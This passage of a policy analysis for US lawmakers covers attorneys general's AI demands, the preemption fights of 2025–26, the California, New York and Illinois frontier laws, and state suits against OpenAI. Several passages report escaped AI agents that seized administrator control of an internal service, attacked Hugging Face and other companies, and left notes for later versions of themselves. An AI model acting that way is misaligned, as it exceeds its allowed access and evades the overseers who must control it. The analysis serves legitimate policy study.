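A 1992 law on nuclear testing shows how far Congress can go. It stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a small number afterwards under strict conditions, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. It also required the president to report on a plan for a worldwide ban. Negotiators finished a test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. An AI bill could similarly set a domestic limit that lapses if other countries don't adopt comparable limits within a fixed period.

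Limits on AI training would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but nobody outside a data centre can easily distinguish a prohibited training run from ordinary computing. Inspectors might count advanced chips, monitor electricity use or examine records from the chips. Congress can fund research on these methods now. It can also require American companies to report their largest training runs, which would give US negotiators a system already tried at home.

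### The Manchester Compact and talks with China

Two months after the attorneys general sent their letter, Britain offered a possible forum for an international agreement. On November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

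The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it. The proposal also overlaps substantially with the attorneys general's demands on testing and incidents. As announced, it does not include a limit on the pace of development or a ban on superintelligence, so joining it would only partly meet the fourth demand. Business Quarter's December article *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Burnham has indicated the international principles should come before a British AI law. If other governments also wait for an agreement before legislating, the compact could delay national rules.

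The Trump administration's published positions offer little support for an agreement with China on the pace of AI development. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race the United States had to win and called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. At home the administration has preferred self-regulation, and Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a new safety framework from President Trump that takes this approach.

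Washington and Beijing could still hold direct talks, which would not require an international body. The 2025 statements also predate the attack on Hugging Face. A sponsor should ask the State Department where any talks stand before drafting this part of a bill, because a clause supporting existing negotiations would be very different from one meant to start them.

### Whether slowing down helps China

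The main objection to any slowdown is that Chinese developers would not have to follow it. If American labs paused, Chinese labs could catch up, and the United States might permanently lose military and economic advantages. The most capable AI might also end up under an authoritarian government and be no safer than before. This is a serious argument against a long American pause without an agreement. Estimates usually put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones, so a pause of several years would probably erase that lead.

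Foreign competition is a much weaker argument against most of what the attorneys general want. Appointing a responsible officer or complying with a whistleblower law would delay a company very little. Better containment could even protect the American lead, so having a rival close behind is a reason to secure models more carefully. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of its internal services, and a foreign intelligence agency that gained the same control might be able to steal a model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

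Supporters of a slowdown also reply that a lead is valuable partly because it gives a country time to work on safety. A delay of a few weeks to fix a dangerous model would still leave American companies ahead. This argument depends on delays staying short, and even short ones could add up. US export restrictions on advanced chips may lengthen the lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal to limit computing power.

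The best argument for talks is that China would also have reasons to want an agreement. Agents that escape from an American lab can attack Chinese computers, and vice versa. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust because they could check compliance. Without reliable verification, though, each side would worry that the other was training in secret, so early agreements would have to be modest. For example, the two governments could agree to warn each other about escaped agents, which requires much less trust than a cap on training.

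### What a reader can check in a bill

The leadership demand is fairly easy to check against a bill's text, as long as the reader looks for powers, duties and pay rules rather than the phrase "unburdened by profit maximization". The text can show much less about international cooperation.

| Demand | Visible in the text | Not visible in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders free of profit pressure | Who can stop training, tests, internal use and release; who can dismiss them; limits on their pay and shares; protection for whistleblowers | Whether they hear about problems in time and use their powers |
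| Safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour | Whether cooperation is mandatory or exempt from antitrust law; government supervision; an expiry date; any effect on state antitrust law | Whether companies use safety meetings to collude, or standards to keep out competitors |
| Pacing AI in the United States | Ceilings or conditions on training; who may change them | Whether the limits slow the most dangerous work |
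| International cooperation | Instructions to negotiate, reporting dates, money for verification, domestic limits that depend on other countries | Whether the president negotiates seriously, and whether China agrees and complies |
| Preventing harmful superintelligence | A definition, warning signs and the power to halt work | Whether the warning signs appear early enough |

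## How the attorneys general's position on preemption developed

The attorneys general had been asking Congress to leave state AI laws alone since May 2025, but their demands on testing, incidents and pace were new in September 2026. All 26 jurisdictions on the September letter had also signed the first letter against preemption, which had 40 signers. Between the two letters, the coalition lost almost all its Republicans and moved from opposing a federal ban on state AI laws to requesting a federal law to regulate AI.

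| Letter | What prompted it | Signers | Republicans among them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025, to Congress | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill | 40 | 15 | The Senate removed the ban in July, 99 to 1 |
| November 25, 2025, to Congress | A proposed ban in the annual defence bill | 36 | 11 | Congress passed the bill without a ban |
| December 17, 2025, to the Federal Communications Commission | An inquiry into overriding state AI laws | 23 | 2 | No vote to win; the White House had already opened other routes |
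| September 23, 2026, to Congress | Attacks by escaped AI agents | 26 | 1 | Pending |

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years. Attorneys general Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, both Democrats, and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, both Republicans, led a letter to Congress opposing the clause. The Arizona Attorney General's Office lists all the signers in *Attorney General Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*.

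The attorneys general objected to the clause mainly because it would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. They wrote that it left Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI", as quoted in StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject 'irresponsible' state AI law moratorium*. The harms they had in mind were mostly ones that consumer protection offices already dealt with, such as explicit deepfakes, deceptive political material and spam calls. They could also point to state action, since 26 states had adopted at least 75 AI measures that year, by the National Conference of State Legislatures' count.

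The House passed the budget bill with the ban included. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the ban and agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who then withdrew her support. Within hours, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn's reversal probably mattered more at that point than any letter, although Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, had helped lead the opposition. More than 260 state legislators had also objected, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

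### The second attempt, in the defence bill

The Trump administration kept trying to limit state AI laws after the vote. Later in July its AI Action Plan proposed withholding some broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. President Trump backed the idea the next day. Quinlan reported that he called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up.

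The attorneys general answered on November 25. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the letter (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025), so its leadership was again bipartisan. The signers repeated that a ban without federal rules would leave people exposed, and they cited newer harms, including voice-cloning scams and chatbots' inappropriate exchanges with children.

The attorneys general also explained more carefully how state AI laws work, describing them as narrow additions to the states' general bans on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. The National Association of Attorneys General gave examples, including laws that protect renters from algorithms that set rents and laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Most of the twenty states with comprehensive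 privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. This defence of state power relied much more on what states had done than on the constitutional principle that they should be free to act.

James, who led the effort for New York, took a broader view. "Every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations," she said in Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress*. Rob Bonta, who also signed, had already sent his own letter on November 21. In it, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) argued that regulation and growth can coexist, since California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of California's AI-specific laws were too recent to have affected where those companies settled.

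Congress passed the defence bill without the ban. As in July, many others had taken the same position as the attorneys general. More than 270 state lawmakers had echoed their letter, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

### The executive order and the letter to the communications regulator

After two defeats in Congress, the administration turned to methods that did not need a vote. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one puts pressure on states indirectly:

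- The Commerce Department must publish a review of state AI laws within 90 days and identify "onerous" ones that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation.
- States with such laws can lose federal broadband money that is not needed for building networks.
- A new task force in the Justice Department must challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

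The FCC had already raised the idea of preempting state AI laws in September, in a notice of inquiry, a request for comments that an agency issues before proposing a rule. On December 17, 23 attorneys general told the commission that it had no authority to preempt these laws and that doing so would harm the states, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. Bonta added that state offices are often the first to hear from consumers and so can spot new threats early.

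The legal argument in that letter should have suited Republicans, because an attorney general can reject an agency's claim to power without wanting AI to be regulated. But Skrmetti of Tennessee and Derek Brown of Utah were the only Republicans who signed. Two Democrats were also missing, Dana Nessel of Michigan and James, who had led the letter to Congress only three weeks earlier. It would be unreasonable to conclude that James had come to support preemption in those three weeks. A missing signature may reflect a deadline, a separate filing or a disagreement over wording, which is a reason to interpret the later lists of signatories with care.

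### What the task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. In her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (US Justice Department, 2026), she gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. She listed three grounds for challenging a law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is "otherwise unlawful".

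Both specific grounds are hard to use. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state AI law is therefore not invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. The second ground applies only when a state law conflicts with a federal regulation, and there are very few federal regulations on AI.

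In the first known case, the Justice Department used the general ground. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law meant to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as housing and employment. The department moved to join the case on April 24. In *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, it argued that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race or sex but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

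The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's law was also the only state law the order singled out. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not answer when asked whether the intervention was connected to the review of state laws meant to give the task force targets. The task force was likely involved, but the department had not confirmed this.

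On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order did not decide whether the law was valid. Weiser, who was defending the law, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend deadlines because state legislators might replace or amend the law before it took effect on June 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

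The intervention could still affect other states. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it might encourage private companies to challenge those states' laws. State legislators may also weaken bills to avoid expensive lawsuits. But the equal protection argument is about discrimination, so it would help little against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk and incident reports.

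In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to lead its work on AI crimes and AI lawsuits, and the older task force is to become part of it under an internal memo of October 13, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward is one of the new group's two leaders. Bondi's memo had made the holder of that post vice chair of the old unit. Suing states is now one duty among several, which could mean fewer lawsuits or could give the same lawyers more resources.

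### The signers compared

The published lists for November 2025 and September 2026 have 23 jurisdictions in common.

| | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Signed both (23) | West: Arizona, California, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington. Northeast: Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont. Midwest: Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Wisconsin. South: Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina. Outside the states: American Samoa, District of Columbia |
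| November 2025 only (13) | Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Northern Mariana Islands, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, US Virgin Islands, Utah |
| September 2026 only (3) | Colorado, Oklahoma, Virginia |

Several accounts of the November letter contain errors, so details are best checked against its signature pages. Reuters counted 35 states and the District of Columbia, but the 36 signers were 32 states, the District and three territories. The association's web page for the letter lists "NE" (Nebraska) where its press release lists Nevada. Nevada is almost certainly right, because Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* lists Nebraska among the states that did not sign. The same law firm mistakenly links the letter to the budget bill, which had become law months earlier.

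Cohen Seglias counted 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from the territories among the signers in November 2025. All 22 Democratic offices signed again in September 2026, but none of the 11 Republican ones did. The Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands also dropped out. None of the 11 Republican offices had passed to a Democrat in the meantime, so elections don't explain the losses. New Jersey got a new attorney general in January 2026, when one Democratic governor succeeded another, and stayed in the coalition.

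The three that joined were really returning, since all of them had signed in May 2025. They had been absent in November for different reasons:

- **Colorado.** Weiser's separate letter also opposed the moratorium, so his absence from the joint one was not a change of side.
- **Virginia.** Jason Miyares, a Republican, signed in May. He did not sign the November letter, which went out three weeks after he lost his bid for re-election. His Democratic successor, Jay Jones, signed in September 2026.
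- **Oklahoma.** Gentner Drummond, a Republican, held the office throughout. He signed in May 2025, stayed out in November and came back in September 2026.

Republican support had begun to fall well before the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 15 Republicans who signed in May 2025, the attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia did not sign again in November. Idaho's Raúl Labrador was the only Republican who joined. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond is the only Republican who signed both the first letter and the September 2026 letter.

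### From resisting a ban to asking for a law

The 2025 letters were easy to agree on because they asked Congress to do nothing. Attorneys general who wanted strict AI laws could sign them, and so could those who wanted hardly any but thought states should decide. Signing the September 2026 letter meant supporting federal testing, government-led investigations and international cooperation on pace, and a Republican who opposed the bans might object to any of those.

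In 2025 the attorneys general were mostly concerned with what people and businesses do with AI, such as scammers cloning voices or landlords using algorithms to raise rents. In 2026 they were concerned with what happens inside a frontier developer before it releases anything. State consumer protection offices have much less experience with this second kind of problem than with the first, and few have staff who could tell whether a test environment is secure. That may be why attorneys general who distrust Washington still asked for federal help.

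The attorneys general's reasoning also changed, though less obviously. Both 2025 letters to Congress relied heavily on federal inaction, and in November the signers offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" if it was serious about AI. A member of Congress could take that as willingness to accept a single national standard in exchange for a strong federal law. In a separate letter, Weiser went further and was open to preemption under a robust federal framework. In September 2026 the attorneys general asked for a strong federal law but ruled out accepting a single national standard in return.

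That request requires an argument the 2025 letters did not need. Once Congress has passed demanding rules, the attorneys general can no longer object that preempting state law would leave people unprotected. They need to show that state laws would still add something, for example because states can act faster, enforce more often or cover harms that a federal law leaves out. The November letter can still help a bill's sponsor make this case, since its examples of narrow state laws concern deepfakes, rents and privacy, which a federal law on frontier developers would probably not cover.

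In June 2026, three months before the attorneys general's letter, two members of the House, one from each party, attempted a compromise. They released a draft bill that combined some federal requirements with a three-year ban on state regulation. In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter published by Check My Ads, advocacy groups told congressional leaders that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" but that Congress should not have to accept a ban to get them. The attorneys general's September demands are incompatible with such a compromise.

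Asking for a federal law also creates a legal risk that the 2025 letters did not. The Justice Department has struggled to find grounds to challenge state AI laws, partly because there is so little federal law for them to conflict with. A federal statute on testing or incident reports could provide those grounds. Even if Congress never mentioned state law, the department or a company could argue that a stricter state rule obstructs the federal scheme, and courts sometimes accept such arguments. A bill that meets the first five demands but does not address the sixth could therefore leave state laws more open to challenge than they are now. To avoid this risk, the bill needs a savings clause, a provision stating which state laws it leaves in force.

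### Why the Republicans left

The reasons are unproven, but the most natural explanation is the content of the letter. An attorney general who wants little AI regulation could still oppose a ban on state AI laws, but could not consistently support the September demands. That would also explain why every Democrat stayed.

Another possibility is that Republicans did not want to oppose President Trump, but the timing only partly supports this. Eleven of them signed the November letter a week after he publicly asked Congress for preemption, so his wishes alone did not stop them. Only two signed the FCC letter, sent six days after his executive order, but that letter addressed a narrower question and also lost two Democratic signers. James's leadership is an even weaker explanation, since those 11 Republicans signed a letter she helped lead.

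Idaho and Kansas, which signed in November 2025 but not in September 2026, still pursued state action. They were among eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Of the eight attorneys general, only Arizona's had signed the September letter. Arkansas also sued. Its Republican attorney general, Tim Griffin, had not signed the November letter but had praised the removal of the earlier ban, as Cohen Seglias noted.

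Attorneys general of both parties also still write to Congress together about technology. On November 4, 2026, the National Association of Attorneys General announced a letter from 45 of them on protecting children online. An attorney general who would not endorse federal safety tests might still defend a state's right to enforce its own laws, and 16 Republican offices signed at least one of the two 2025 letters to Congress defending that right. A sponsor looking for Republican support should therefore ask about the protection of state laws separately from the rest of the bill.

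## State laws and legal action already in use

A federal law that preempts state AI rules would displace the three state laws written for frontier developers. If Congress worded it broadly, it could also block lawsuits under more general laws, mainly bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, which ten states have used against OpenAI. The frontier laws are mostly about disclosure, and two of them don't take effect until January 2027. The general laws are vaguer but have led to much more legal action.

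### The three frontier laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. Each applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are those companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

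The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using models in-house. Legislators left most of the content to the company, so it can limit its obligations under the framework by promising less.

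A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use. No frontier developer of any size may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics as California's law, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. California's law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" them, so a page of general principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final act omits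 the independent audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

Only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

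The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations, including following its own framework, but does not have to test any models. The auditor must also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. This requirement comes close to the attorneys general's demand for safety leaders who can make critical decisions, though it doesn't remove the pressure to make a profit.

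| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits start on January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
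| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | For safety staff |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The whistleblower clauses in California and Illinois protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A research engineer who came across the agents' message board in May might not have qualified, and would then have had to rely on general whistleblower law. California does more than Illinois to help an employee who sues. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

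The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so, a gap that a federal law could close.

There is little evidence so far that frontier AI laws work. Only California's is in force, and the state decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. These laws are more useful for making companies' promises enforceable, since a company that ignores its published framework is breaking the law.

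### Whether the three laws are a patchwork

Opponents of state AI laws complain that companies face a patchwork of rules. Law firms disagree about whether the three frontier laws fit that description. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that they have created a national standard in practice. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork and notes that Illinois's audit rule goes significantly further than the other states' laws.

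A developer with $1 billion in revenue that releases a model nationwide in 2028 could publish one framework for California, New York and Illinois, provided it was detailed enough for New York. One release report would also work for all three states if its summaries were machine-readable, which only Illinois requires. A system for reporting incidents within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline.

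Other duties would differ:

- **Registration.** The company would file with New York and Illinois, naming its main owners and three contacts, and renew on different schedules. California has no equivalent.
- **Internal risks.** It would send summaries to an agency in each state, normally every three months. In California it could set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York it would need the state's agreement.
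- **Incidents.** It would report to one office each in California and New York, and to both an agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Audit.** It would need an auditor for Illinois only.

The company could obey each state's law without breaking another's. Most of the extra work is sending similar information to several offices, and the audit is probably the only large expense. However, each state could seek its own penalty for the same unreported incident.

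AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Their support weakens the argument that adding a third state made compliance unworkable, though it doesn't prove that the law is wise.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger as a prediction. New York's office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and a fourth state could pass a very different law. State AI laws on other subjects, such as Colorado's on discrimination, also don't follow a common model. The strength of the patchwork argument for one national rule therefore depends on which state laws it refers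 to.

Congress could also reduce the duplication without preempting state laws. California and New York can accept federal incident reports in place of their own. Illinois would have to accept compliance with a federal law as compliance with its whole act if the federal law required equivalent incident reports and independent audits and dealt with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A federal law without audits would not replace even Illinois's incident reports, so omitting audits to save companies money could leave them with more paperwork.

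### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something important to their decisions. A practice can be unfair even without lies, for example if it causes serious harm that customers can't reasonably avoid. These laws let attorneys general sue over a new technology without waiting for a law about it. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service, as the first state action of this kind.

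**Florida** sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that they knowingly sold a dangerous chatbot and that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida is seeking damages, up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits. It is also seeking a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). State prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation the month before the lawsuit.

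Eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effect on users, especially teenagers, but the states also accused OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by leading people to believe that it tested ChatGPT adequately (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

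The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of them also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This limit is more specific than anything in the September letter, which only one of the eight attorneys general signed. A Republican who doesn't want Congress to regulate AI may still be willing to ask a state judge to restrict one company.

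OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for children and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger safeguards. The Associated Press noted that the states' allegations may all concern events before that release, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new safeguards did not work as intended.

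On November 16, **California** filed the suit most closely tied to the attack on Hugging Face. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct endangers enough people to be a public nuisance. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

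Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from those practices. He is also asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of misleading messages a company sent, which could produce a far larger sum. Either way, an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI.

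*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered other companies' systems, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safety practices.

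All ten suits appear to be at an early stage, and the states face legal difficulties. Consumer protection law fits the complaints about ChatGPT better than the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack's main victim was another company, not a customer misled by advertising. A deception claim also depends on what the company told people. If the states win such claims, developers may respond by promising less, which is a good reason for a law to require a safety framework and set its minimum contents.

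A public nuisance claim doesn't require a false promise, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017. Oklahoma's highest court threw out one against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that the trial court had stretched the law too far. Nobody yet knows how judges will treat the training and testing of AI models.

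The states may not need to win at trial. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The attorneys general obtained those terms without a new statute. The OpenAI cases may end differently, because far more states took part in the Meta case and its claims concerned children's use of a product.

### Letters, subpoenas and the whistleblower portal

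Attorneys general usually apply pressure before they sue. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about harm from chatbots, particularly to vulnerable people. They demanded more quality control and stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). By June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

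Bird led a much sharper letter on August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen Republicans signed it (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any on agents that left notes for later versions of themselves, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

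The request to stop testing had no legal force by itself, because only a court could order a stop. The demand to preserve records had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties from a judge if a lawsuit follows. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and six of the 15 signers were among the eight states that sued in October.

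The August signers relied on existing laws, but Bird's reasons overlap with the September coalition's. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), she called AI a powerful tool when "harnessed safely" and accused OpenAI of playing down the breach. Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma signed both letters, which is consistent because an attorney general can enforce state law while asking for federal rules. A sponsor seeking Republican votes could start with the subjects in the August letter, especially preserving evidence and protecting whistleblowers.

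About a week before the September letter, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office could learn through the portal of dangers that a company has not reported or does not have to report. But the portal only collects information, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so a worker whose employer retaliates would have to rely on New York's general labour law.

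### What state action can and cannot reach

States can force an AI company to hand over documents, punish it for misleading the public and ask a court to change how it operates. The effects can extend far beyond one state, because a developer can't easily limit safer training to the models it offers in California. This is an advantage if a state gets the rules right, but a reasonable objection to making policy through lawsuits is that a judge in Idaho could in effect decide how OpenAI develops models for the whole country.

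None of the three frontier laws lets a state test a model, delay its release or halt its training. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without registering. Developers must provide information and pay money to register, but they don't have to prove that a model is safe. A court could order more, but usually after something has gone wrong. California, for example, sued almost four months after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack.

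State offices also employ many lawyers and investigators but few people who could run a frontier model in a secure laboratory. New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help them hire some specialists. It would still be wasteful for dozens of states to build their own testing centres when the federal one is short of money. Illinois instead makes companies pay private auditors, who may be able to judge a company's procedures but won't necessarily know how dangerous its models are.

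Classification limits states more firmly. The National Security Agency's benchmark of hacking ability is classified, and state investigators have no general right to see the results. Even a state official with a security clearance couldn't use them in open court. The frontier laws also don't cover risks from lawful federal activity, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. As a result, states may have less information about the models most important to national security than about any others.

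State laws are hard to enforce against foreign developers. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so in principle it could apply to a Chinese company. But a company with no American office or assets could ignore a New York subpoena and refuse to pay a fine, while people in the state kept downloading its models. The federal government has more ways to apply pressure, including sanctions and export controls, but those can't recall a model once people around the world have copies of its weights.

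## Writing the clauses on state law and state enforcement

A federal law could reach the models and records that states can't, but it could also displace state laws that its sponsors meant to keep. A drafter should separate the attorneys general's last two demands, on preemption and state enforcement, because a bill can easily meet one but not the other.

### How federal law displaces state law

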